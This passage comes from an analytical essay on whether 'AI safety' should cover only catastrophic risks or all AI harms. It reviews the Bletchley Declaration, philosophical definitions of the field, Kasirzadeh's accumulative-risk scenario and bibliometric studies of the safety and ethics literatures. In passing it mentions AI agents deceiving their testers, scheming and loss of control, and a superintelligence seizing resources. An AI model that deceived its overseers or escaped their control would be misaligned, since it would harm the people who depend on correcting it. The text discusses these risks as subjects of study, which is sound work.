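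The standard also doesn't work as a definition of a safe system. If more capable models give fewer dangerous medical answers, patients are safer, even if the improvement correlates perfectly with capability. The study's advice is about where to spend money. Companies will make models more capable anyway, so it recommends that safety researchers work on problems that greater capability won't solve.

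Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, report a related complaint from engineers that AI ethics' calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be difficult to turn into specific changes to a model or its training. But Discrim-Eval quantifies one kind of injustice, and AI safety has vague goals too, since "human values" are no easier to measure than "justice".

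Even research on a narrower subject can lack a reliable measure of safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four AI agent safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, did best of 18 models at not completing harmful tasks, but this may be partly because it was too weak to carry them out. When it judged records of other agents' behaviour, it recognised only 4% of the harmless ones as harmless, the worst result of the 18. On the judging test's main measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

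Wang and colleagues also found that small samples can mislead. The ability to recognise harmless records correlated at 85% with a test of general knowledge across their first nine models, but at 16% across 20 models. Ren and colleagues' exact percentages come from at most 26 models, so they deserve some caution. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, concluded that the field covers many risks but lacks mature methods.

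A broad concept can still guide tests and budgets if people rank the harms within it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks, using a definition of safety about as broad as the British government's. It reports that 79% score safety as pass or fail and ignore how severe a failure would be, and it recommends multiplying severity by likelihood. Suppose biased advice does one unit of harm and occurs in one conversation in a hundred, while help with a weapon does a million units of harm and occurs in one conversation in ten million. The expected harm per conversation is 0.01 units from bias and 0.1 from weapons. An evaluator with a limited budget should then start with weapons, but bias is still a safety problem. These numbers are invented, and realistic ones are very hard to find for disasters that have never happened.

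### Rival states can agree about shared dangers

An international agreement needs the consent of governments that may distrust one another. These governments disagree deeply about rights, but all of them would suffer from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could control. More rival governments should therefore be willing to sign a text about severe shared dangers than one about rights.

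People with different opinions of the summit agreed that China's presence mattered. In the University of Oxford's reactions to the summit, Robert Trager, director of an AI governance research group, praised Britain for including China and not copying the G7. John Tasioulas, who disliked the emphasis on existential risk, thought bringing China into the discussion was perhaps the summit's biggest achievement.

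The Bletchley Declaration is nevertheless poor evidence for the argument, because governments including China, Saudi Arabia and the United States agreed to a fairly broad text. The UK government (2023) announced it as a shared understanding of frontier AI, but the declaration also calls for attention to human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* concluded that earlier worries about a narrow framing had been "somewhat misplaced".

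The declaration's broad scope may even have helped it attract signatories. These included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and India, and the text promises to help developing countries build AI capacity and to narrow the digital divide. A declaration only about misuse and loss of control would have offered these governments less.

A defender of the argument can reply that the broad passages were easy to accept because they require little. The declaration twice allows for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A government could agree that human rights need protection without changing any of its policies. The commitments on frontier AI are more specific, but countries promised to act on those risks only "as appropriate".

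More demanding texts would test the argument better, but there are few of them. China took no part in negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, which fits the argument, but the reason may simply be that China is neither a member nor an observer of the Council. The UK government's statement on testing frontier models, from the summit's second day, fits less well. It concerned severe risks and was more concrete than the Declaration, yet it did not include China. That absence doesn't prove that China refused to take part.

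Cooperation on severe risks can also be difficult because a government that explains how it tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks may reveal what it knows about carrying them out itself. Rival governments have less to hide when they compare ways to detect bias in hiring.

Later summits do not support the argument either. In Paris, China signed a broad statement that the United States and Britain rejected, and in New Delhi all three supported a text that did not contain the word "safety". Rival governments seem to care more about how much a text requires of them than about how many harms it covers.

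### A narrow field or a narrow agenda?

The arguments from division of labour and from international agreement are about what a particular group of people should do together. They can justify a short agenda, but they give no reason to think that bias is not a safety problem. Alina Patelli, a computer scientist at Aston University, defended the summit's short agenda to the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with expert comments. She said the summit's scope was appropriate and approved of limiting it to five objectives and a small number of participants.

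The argument from distinctive danger supports a separate field, because specialists who study how an agent might deceive its testers need shared methods and need to read one another's work. To some extent the field already exists. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to sort 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and ethics, and found that 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. But a field built around this danger would have to cover failures well short of catastrophe, as well as older models that remain dangerous. Its researchers could also call it "frontier AI safety", as the Bletchley signatories did, and leave "AI safety" for the wider subject.

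The need for usable concepts is a reason to define several fields precisely, but it doesn't determine which of them should be called "AI safety". Someone dividing a budget needs to know how much will go to work on biosecurity, the control of agents and discrimination. A single heading wouldn't show this, even if it covered only catastrophes.

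## What are the arguments for a broad scope?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most detailed argument for a broad scope. They want AI safety to include all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, because they think this aim unites the field and that more people would get hurt under any other boundary. Some other writers object that a small group decides what counts as a safety problem. Others warn that ordinary harms could build up into a catastrophe, or suspect that a narrow definition helps companies avoid regulation of products they already sell.

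### Three definitions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions of AI safety, which they call conceptions.

| Definition | Research counts as AI safety if it | Example of research left out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI | Designing AI tools for new forms of political representation |
| Catastrophic Conception | aims only or mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from future systems | Reducing bias in a hiring program already in use |
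| Engineering Conception | applies the methods of safety engineering to AI | A philosophical argument about whether machines would seek power |

They take the Engineering Conception largely from Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, whose three layers of evaluation borrow from safety engineering. This reading is a little unfair, because Weidinger and colleagues claimed that their approach could help people in AI ethics and AI safety coordinate their work, which doesn't require them to join the same discipline.

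Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers profess the Safety Conception but apply a narrower one. Philosophers distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they are using, from the operative concept, which determines how they use the word in practice. For example, a doctor's surgery might define "urgent" as anything that needs treatment the same day, while its receptionists offer same-day appointments only for chest pain and feverish children.

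Harding and Kirk-Giannini find evidence of the operative concept in how safety researchers introduce their subject. According to the AI Alignment Forum, a website where these researchers discuss their work, the site exists mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, begins an introduction to "AGI safety" with the prospect of humanity losing control of its future.

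These examples show what many researchers care about most, but they are weaker evidence of what researchers think the term covers. The Alignment Forum is about alignment, which is one part of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini interpret the "long-tail risks" in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper as roughly catastrophic risks, but the paper's examples also include ordinary traffic hazards.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against having a separate discipline for existential risks at all, "regardless of what label it gives this discipline", so renaming the narrow field "AGI safety" or "frontier AI safety" would not satisfy them. They ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. The fact that many people use the term more narrowly is therefore not an objection to their view. They judge each definition by whether it explains what unites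 the field and whether it helps to reduce harm.

### What do the field's projects have in common?

The argument about unity has four steps:

1. A good definition explains why the field's central projects belong together.
2. Those projects are very different. They include philosophical work on whether machines would seek power and technical work on detecting unusual inputs.
3. What they share is the aim of preventing or reducing harm from AI.
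4. A narrower definition would leave out some central projects, and a wider one would add projects that have nothing in common with the rest.

In support of the fourth step, Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that its methods work for many kinds of risk. Interpretability research, for instance, which studies how a model turns inputs into outputs, could reveal that a model is deceiving its users or discriminating against them. The Engineering Conception would leave out the philosophical arguments that first made many people worry about superintelligence, so a broad definition also keeps some research on catastrophes in scope.

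Their best example is that language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because the text used to train them contains both. A developer who finds a good way to filter out one could probably adapt it to the other. Instructions for making a pathogen would have been a better example, since most bombs fall well short of catastrophe, but the argument would be the same.

The example shows that the two harms have a common cause, but the Safety Conception groups research by its aim, and research with a single aim can address harms with different causes. A scoring model that wrongly denies people benefits has learned nothing from hate speech on the internet, and correcting it may require quite different skills. If common causes unite a field, work on this model belongs in a different one.

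A common aim does not always make a single field. Cars harm people through crashes and exhaust fumes, but "road safety" usually means preventing crashes, and other specialists study the fumes. This division seems sensible because the two problems need different expertise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that AI's harms overlap more, since one chatbot can give biased advice, leak private information and help with a cyberattack. That reply is good for general-purpose models but weaker for simple specialised systems.

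Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object that the Catastrophic Conception makes too much depend on how researchers present their work. Two papers might describe similar experiments on existing models, but only the one whose authors say it will help with future systems would count as AI safety. Their own definition has a similar problem because it requires a project to aim at reducing harm. If two researchers did identical interpretability work, one to catch deceptive models and the other out of curiosity, only the first would be doing AI safety.

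### Would a single field prevent more harm?

Nobody gets hurt by a definition directly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a field affect which projects get money and which experts governments consult, and that these decisions affect how much harm AI does. They then compare three imaginary research communities:

- In the Safe Scenario, people rank projects by how much harm from AI they would prevent, and governments consult experts according to how much they know about preventing it.
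- In the Catastrophic Scenario, they do the same but consider only catastrophic harm from future systems.
- In the Engineering Scenario, they consider every harm but only projects and experts that use engineering methods.

In the Catastrophic and Engineering Scenarios, some useful projects and experts lose out automatically, however much harm they could prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the Safe Scenario would be safer than either of these, and safer than any other way of setting priorities.

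The best choice from a list cannot be worse than the best choice from part of it. Suppose a funder has £10 million, and three projects cost £5 million each. Better screening of DNA orders would prevent 10 units of harm, correcting wrongful benefits decisions would prevent 8, and catching deceptive AI agents would prevent 6. A funder who considers only catastrophes would choose DNA screening and deceptive agents and prevent 16 units of harm, while one who considers all harms would choose DNA screening and benefits decisions and prevent 18.

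But the funder could make this choice even if the three projects belonged to three separate fields. A government can divide its medical research budget between cancer and malaria even though different scientists study them and publish in different journals. So the comparison shows that funders should consider every kind of harm, which doesn't require the researchers to share a field.

The point about experts is a better argument for a single field. A funder has to ask somebody how much harm each project would prevent, and officials who want advice on "AI safety" will probably ask people known for that subject. None of the first partner organisations of the British taskforce of 2023 was known mainly for research on bias. Officials could also solve this problem by consulting several fields, but they would first have to realise that the people they usually ask cover only part of the subject.

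The scenarios also leave out work in other fields. If AI safety researchers worked only on catastrophes, AI ethics researchers would presumably still study bias. The harm from this division would depend on whether AI ethics had enough money and influence.

The comparison also leaves out the benefits of specialisation. Specialists share methods and can spot one another's mistakes. A journal that covered every harm from AI would need some reviewers who could check a mathematical proof about power-seeking and others who could judge interviews with benefits claimants. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on toxic language to follow progress in interpretability, and researchers on AI deception to learn from studies of misinformation. This is good advice, but researchers can follow it by reading each other's papers.

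Harding and Kirk-Giannini think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research on social and catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences. The Safety Conception could allow for more specialisation than this if AI safety became a broad field with many specialties, like medicine, where cardiologists and psychiatrists don't treat each other's patients. That version of the proposal would be easy to accept.

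### Would work on catastrophes lose priority?

Some people worry that research on catastrophes would suffer if the field were broader. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would only lose its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than other research, it will still get priority in the Safe Scenario. If it doesn't, then giving it priority makes people less safe.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also suspect that research on catastrophes will turn out not to deserve priority, but they give no estimates to support this. So the people who worry about the proposal have understood it correctly. They disagree with Harding and Kirk-Giannini about which research prevents the most harm, and no definition of AI safety can settle that disagreement.

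The reply also assumes that people can judge merit reasonably well. Suppose a model is estimated to help with weapons once in ten million conversations, and at that rate the help does ten times as much expected harm as biased advice. If the true rate is once in a billion, biased advice does ten times as much expected harm as help with weapons. Nobody can yet measure such small probabilities reliably.

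Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that technical work is much easier to do and assess when the system already exists. In a merged field, reviewers who like clear results might therefore favour research on present harms even when research on future ones deserved more support. To guard against this, a funder could reserve part of the budget for catastrophes as insurance. That would be a mistake under the Safe Scenario's rules, but it may be wiser than trusting a ranking that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

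Some measures help with both kinds of harm. Davies and Birtwistle wrote that broadening the Bletchley agenda "need not be a zero-sum game", because testing before release, holding companies accountable and involving the public would help to manage many risks. This is true of laws and institutions that serve several purposes, but less true of testers' time, since hours spent looking for bias can't also be spent checking what information a model can provide about pathogens.

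### What does the Safety Conception exclude?

The Safety Conception is narrower than it sounds, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out research that raises moral questions about AI but does not aim to reduce harm. For example, a city might let an accurate and unbiased program allocate all its public housing without asking residents whether they agreed. Even if the program harmed nobody, one could ask what gave officials the right to hand over the decision. Such questions about power and legitimacy mostly fall outside the definition.

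They also exclude work that mainly seeks justice for people AI has already harmed, so their definition is narrower than the Ada Lovelace Institute's, which includes redress. Under their definition, explaining a decision to the person it affects isn't AI safety either if the purpose is to respect her and the explanation won't prevent future harm. The definition also excludes research on how AI could help people flourish.

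The boundary is hard to draw because the paper does not define "harm". Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that research on the private concentration of power clearly belongs to AI safety, but that many questions about power do not. They may mean that a question about power belongs when the power leads to harm. But some philosophers consider living under another person's unchecked power a harm in itself, however kindly that person behaves. On that view, the housing program is a safety problem after all. The safety engineers' traditional list of harms, on the other hand, would exclude much of the research on bias that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to bring in.

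### Who decides what AI safety means?

In July 2023, four months before the summit, *Science* published *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), an editorial by Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. They pointed out that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current products. Governments were also starting to fund safety research. Lazar and Nelson argued that the emerging technical agenda could not answer critical questions about AI, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit its current and potential dangers.

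In the part of the editorial that Fearnley and Habli quote, Lazar and Nelson wrote that people use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. They concluded that "making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too." They were writing about advanced AI, so their argument supports including more harms and more methods, but gives much less support for including simple systems.

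The question in the editorial's title is also about who sets the terms. Davies and Birtwistle suggest this matters because different people suffer different harms. The victims of faked pornography are overwhelmingly women, and those who prepare training data under bad working conditions are mostly poor workers in the Global South. A group with few women and no data workers could easily underestimate both problems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* adds that the expertise needed to reduce harm effectively and legitimately often lies outside the companies that develop AI.

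How outsiders should take part is unclear. Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Lazar helped to organise a meeting at Stanford University that brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). An account by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society says that community groups are notably absent from much work on AI safety and may have valuable knowledge, but that their precise role is still an open question. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, suggested that companies would first have to be more open about how they develop models, so that people could see where getting involved would make a difference.

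More fundamentally, anyone who thinks the public should decide what AI safety covers has to accept that a fair process might produce a narrow definition. A citizens' assembly with members from every community could decide that preventing engineered pandemics matters most and that other bodies should handle bias. In 2025 the elected governments of Britain and the United States did narrow the work of their institutes, though this is weak evidence of what the public wants, because voters rarely choose a government for its definition of AI safety.

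### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe?

Silva and Oduro make the stronger claim that the scope of "safety" determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as though he represented all of humanity. In their view, AI safety researchers make the same mistake when they say they are protecting humanity but classify harm to Black people as a matter for AI ethics.

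They argue that severity does not explain the difference. Anti-Blackness, the view of Black people as less than human, was used to justify slavery and colonialism, and it still affects health care, hiring and policing. If those harms count as catastrophic, a field that aims to prevent catastrophes cannot exclude them just because they affect one group more than others.

Preventing extinction does not favour any group, because extinction would kill everyone. But official definitions of catastrophe start much lower. California's law on frontier models covers certain single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, such as a chemical attack that killed 51 people with a frontier model's expert help. Researchers have documented a health program that referred too few Black patients for care. Suppose a similar program, running on a frontier model, caused one avoidable death a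 year at each of 100 hospitals. The deaths in one year would be twice the law's threshold, but the law would not cover them because they would not happen in a single incident.

The law treats patients of every race the same way, since it would also exclude white patients who died one at a time. But discrimination usually harms people one decision at a time, so a rule about single incidents will tend to miss it. Silva and Oduro are therefore partly right. Severity alone does not explain what the law covers, although in this case coverage depends on how suddenly people die, and only indirectly on who they are.

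Silva and Oduro also cite research in which efforts to make models safer themselves caused harm. Attempts to remove toxic language and to align models worked badly for some racial groups, especially speakers of African American English. These cases make it hard to keep bias entirely outside AI safety, because checking whether a safety measure works should include checking whom it hurts.

Silva and Oduro's argument about the field's origins is less convincing. They follow Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing AI safety to eugenics, through ideas about intelligence that influenced some of the field's founders. This history might explain why some researchers overlook racism, but it can't show that a model is harmless or that a risk of losing control is imaginary. Silva and Oduro test their wider theory against almost 70,000 conference papers.

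### Can ordinary harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Another argument for a broad scope starts from concern about existential risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive and accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent system suddenly destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. A well-known example is a machine that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do so. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller problems gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

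In the accumulative process, different AI systems cause local problems, which spread because economic, political and military institutions depend on one another. The problems then make each other worse. A government might increase surveillance, for example, and respond to the resulting protests with even more surveillance. As institutions weaken, they become less able to correct their mistakes, until they collapse after a shock they could once have absorbed.

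Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imaginary world in 2040. Fakes and propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, and criminals break into household devices. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments dealing with their own emergencies fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

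To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable decline, Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 began as a health crisis in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that crises spread quickly, but an existential catastrophe also has to be permanent. Most economies recovered, so the pandemic is at least as good an example of resilience.

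Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting problems by arguing that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should develop ways to monitor it. This is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't establish how likely the catastrophe is. If the scenario needed five independent developments with a 50% chance each, all five would happen only about 3% of the time. But in the scenario each problem makes the others more likely, so the probability could be much higher. A decisive catastrophe also requires several things to go wrong, and Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative kind is less plausible. However, there is no strong evidence that it is equally likely.

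The scenario also relies heavily on dangers that supporters of a narrow scope already worry about. In it, terrorists have been using AI to design pathogens, and the final shock is a huge cyberattack. It isn't clear that society would collapse from lost jobs, surveillance and discrimination alone.

If the argument works, someone who cares only about existential risk still has a reason to study some ordinary harms. This applies to specialised systems as well as frontier models, because a simple surveillance program could also weaken a democracy. But the argument does not support including every harm, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. The case of a woman who wrongly lost her benefits, and then her home, would count if such errors were destroying trust in government, but not because of her loss alone. The Safety Conception would include her case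 either way.

Addressing accumulative risk also doesn't require a single institution. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced systems, alongside a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

### Does a narrow meaning help companies avoid regulation?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if AI safety concerns only future catastrophes, developers can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They call this "safety-washing". Ren and colleagues used the same term to criticise a different practice, presenting a more capable model as a safer one. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's sense, a company might do excellent research on superintelligence and still be safety-washing if it used that research to deflect questions about a chatbot that gives people dangerous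 medical advice.

Some evidence suggests that a narrow definition could be useful to companies in this way. The industry's 2023 definition of frontier models would have exempted everything then on sale, and most developers' own safety frameworks still let them release a biased product. But this shows only that companies have the opportunity. Showing that they take it would require evidence that they cite future catastrophes when they oppose rules for present products.

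A narrow scope can also lead to regulation. California and New York have passed laws about catastrophic risk that apply to models that companies have already released. A developer that only pretended to care about catastrophes would have little reason to welcome these laws.

Companies could exploit a broad definition just as easily, by advertising progress on minor harms while neglecting severe ones. Even a broad definition adopted sincerely may not satisfy critics. Chen (2023) objected in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that Vice-President Harris's speech in London, despite its attention to present harms, still "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'".

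Opponents of regulation have also used the broad meaning. *Alignment and Safety, Part One*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that the Trump administration and technology interests associated AI safety with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. It adds that this was easier because early efforts to make language models safe had focused on racial and gender bias.

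## Does concern with extreme risks crowd out work on present harms?

There is no good evidence of crowding out, though nobody has properly studied funding or legislators' time, where it would matter most. Safety and ethics researchers do tend to work separately. Conference papers on AI safety have increased much faster than those on AI ethics since 2020, but ethics papers still nearly quadrupled. In experiments, people who read headlines about AI destroying humanity did not consistently become less worried about harms such as bias.

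The claim that extreme risks are a distraction became common in 2023. An editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warned in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that attention to extinction might keep society from dealing with the dangers it already faces. In Roytburg and Miller's summary of the argument, talent, money and attention are limited, so worry about an unlikely but enormous disaster takes them away from harms that are already happening, especially to marginalised communities.

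The crowding-out argument is about cause and effect, which makes it hard to test. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps and questions each one. For example, critics say that talk of extinction brings hype and investment to AI, and that the hype draws attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did cause the hype, it might not distract anyone from present harms.

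People also conflate three claims: that the two research communities are divided, that one grows at the other's expense, and that talk of extreme risk makes the public care less about present harm. Any of these could be true without the others. If the two communities seldom write papers together, for example, it doesn't follow that either is taking the other's grants.

### How divided are the researchers?

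Roytburg and Miller measured the division by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then discarded irrelevant papers, which left 6,442.

They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. They scored authors the same way across all their papers. They then left out anyone with only one paper and drew a network of 4,564 authors, linking any two who had written together. The network's homophily, the fraction of links that join people in the same camp, was 83.1%.

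The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because it counts each collaboration between the camps once, while the separate figures count it against each camp. Suppose that, of 100 collaborations, 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the camps. Overall, 83% stay within a camp, but safety researchers stay within theirs in 47 cases out of 64, and ethics researchers in 36 out of 53. These proportions match the published ones. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to camp, about 51 of the 100 collaborations would still have stayed within one.

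The measure exaggerates the division because it labels authors using the same papers that connect them. If Ana and Ben write a paper together about biased hiring programs, its ethics terms make both look more like ethics researchers. Someone who has used only safety terms can never appear as the co-author of someone who has used only ethics terms, because the terms in their joint paper would count for both.

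So the collaborations between fields must involve people who had used both vocabularies, as 51% of the authors in the network had. The calculation presumably assigned each of these people to the field they leaned towards. Roytburg and Miller nevertheless describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused" on one field. They checked the figure by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't solve the problem, because shuffling also breaks the connection between an author's label and the papers that produced it.

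Roytburg and Miller's second network avoids most of this circularity. Each point is a paper, labelled by its own keywords, and a line joins any two papers that share an author. Homophily was 71.2%, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Only 46.5% of the lines from safety papers led to other safety papers, so some people who write about safety also write a good deal about ethics. They attribute this overlap to a small number of prolific authors who connect the two literatures.

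They consider these connections fragile because they depend on so few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, carried 88.1% of these chains. (Their abstract gives a similar figure, more than 85%, for 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.) But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 5% still carried 86.4%. The concentration therefore reflects a few people writing a great many papers and has little to do with the division between safety and ethics.

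The two camps were also not very far apart. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be connected in this way to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

Keywords are a crude way to sort papers, because the safety list includes terms that researchers on bias also use, such as "testing", "validation" and "explainability". In a trial on papers sorted by hand, the keywords had false positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, so Roytburg and Miller added the language model. The model removed irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined which camp the rest belonged to. Co-authorship also misses people who read and cite each other's work but don't write together.

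The two communities differ clearly in their methods. Silva and Oduro found that about 10% of ethics papers included studies of people, compared with about 1% of safety papers. Nearly 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers relied on automated measurements, such as a model's score on a benchmark.

### Did ethics research shrink?

Silva and Oduro provide the best figures on whether growth in one field has reduced work in the other. They collected 69,290 papers from ten conferences, seven on machine learning and language technology and three on ethics. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A second model examined the likely safety and ethics papers more closely and removed those in which safety or ethics was only a side issue.

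| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Ethics papers increased in number, and their share of all papers was higher in 2025 than in 2020. Safety research grew 38-fold from almost nothing and overtook ethics research. Together, the two fields rose from about 5% of papers to about 12%, so if safety's growth reduced any other share, it was that of the rest of machine learning.

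At the seven machine-learning and language conferences, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025, while safety had 6.4%. The number of ethics papers there still grew, reaching 836 in 2025, compared with an average of about 460 a year over the whole period. The three ethics venues published 40% of ethics papers in 2020–22 but only 32% in 2023–25, so ethics researchers had not moved to their own conferences.

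Research on race, which most concerns Silva and Oduro, followed the same pattern. It grew from 17 ethics papers in 2020 to 69 in 2025 and remained at 5–7% of ethics research.

These figures can't show how much ethics research there would have been without the boom in safety research. Ethics research might have grown tenfold if students and grants had not gone to safety instead. To find out, someone would have to track individual researchers and their funding and check, for instance, whether universities that hired safety researchers cancelled posts in fairness.

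Growth in safety research also does not necessarily mean growth in research on extreme risks. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

As companies released chatbots, work on attacking and restraining models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. A researcher who stops a chatbot from giving illegal advice may never think about extinction, so much of the growth could be due to ChatGPT even if it looks like one community gaining on another. However, the count of conference papers understates research on extreme risks because it excludes workshops, preprints and company reports.

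Silva and Oduro also found that only 11% of safety abstracts mention any harm AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Part of this gap comes from the instructions they gave the classifier. They defined ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, and safety as research on protecting highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A paper on chatbot bias counted as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models.

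They also told the model that mentioning catastrophic risk does not by itself count as mentioning harm to people. A paper on preventing an AI-assisted pandemic, which might kill millions, could therefore be among the 89% of safety papers counted as mentioning no harm to people or social groups.

Silva and Oduro call the definitions their "main design decision" and acknowledge that race research falls in the ethics class partly because of them. They therefore also recorded how abstracts described racial harm, regardless of the paper's class. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. This result doesn't depend on how they sorted the papers, and it is good evidence that researchers seldom treat racism as a safety problem. It isn't evidence that safety work has reduced the amount of work on racism.

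### A different definition, a different field

*AI Safety for Everyone*, the literature review by Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes a field that looks quite different from the one in Silva and Oduro's figures. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They then followed references from 11 influential safety papers. This gave them 2,783 papers, and they kept 383 after reading them.

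Much of this research is ordinary engineering. The largest group of papers, on noise and outliers, covers problems such as training a classifier when some of the examples have the wrong labels. Other papers present methods for keeping a robot from doing something dangerous while it learns, or for defending a model against inputs that someone has altered to fool it. Some papers discuss existential risk directly, but they belong to the smallest of the eight groups. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technologies such as aviation. They worry that people who doubt predictions of extinction may resist safety measures in general if they think the field is only about extinction.

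Their search terms partly determined this result, since a search for "robust" turns up papers on robustness. Silva and Oduro put the robustness of ordinary models in their separate reliability class, so a paper on improving an image classifier's accuracy on blurry photographs might count as AI safety in one study but not in the other.

Silva and Oduro measured how much such choices matter by comparing their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that appeared in both studies. The two sets of labels agreed for 81% of the papers Roytburg and Miller had labelled ethics, but only 27% of those they had labelled safety. Silva and Oduro classified most of the remaining safety papers as reliability or general machine learning.

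| Study | What counted as safety | Safety papers | What the study found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | Papers found with "safe", "robust" or "align" that aimed to make AI safe, after a human check | 383 | Noise and outliers are the most common concern |
| Roytburg and Miller | Papers with only safety keywords, including robustness and explainability | 2,874 | Safety and ethics are about equal in size |
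| Silva and Oduro | Work on the dangers of highly capable systems, as judged by a language model | 2,182 | Safety overtook ethics in 2025 |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety covers all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, so most of the ethics papers would count as safety papers too. AI safety would then have had up to about 2,500 papers in 2025, and it would make no sense to say that safety had overtaken ethics.

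The review also missed most of the recent growth in AI safety research. It was published in 2025, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished their search on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers from 2023 and eight times as many from 2025. The review also left out most preprints, along with web forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people worried about extinction do much of their writing. It can't establish what share of AI safety work concerns extreme risks, but it does show that plenty of peer-reviewed papers use the term for less extreme problems.

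### Does talk of extinction make people worry less about bias?

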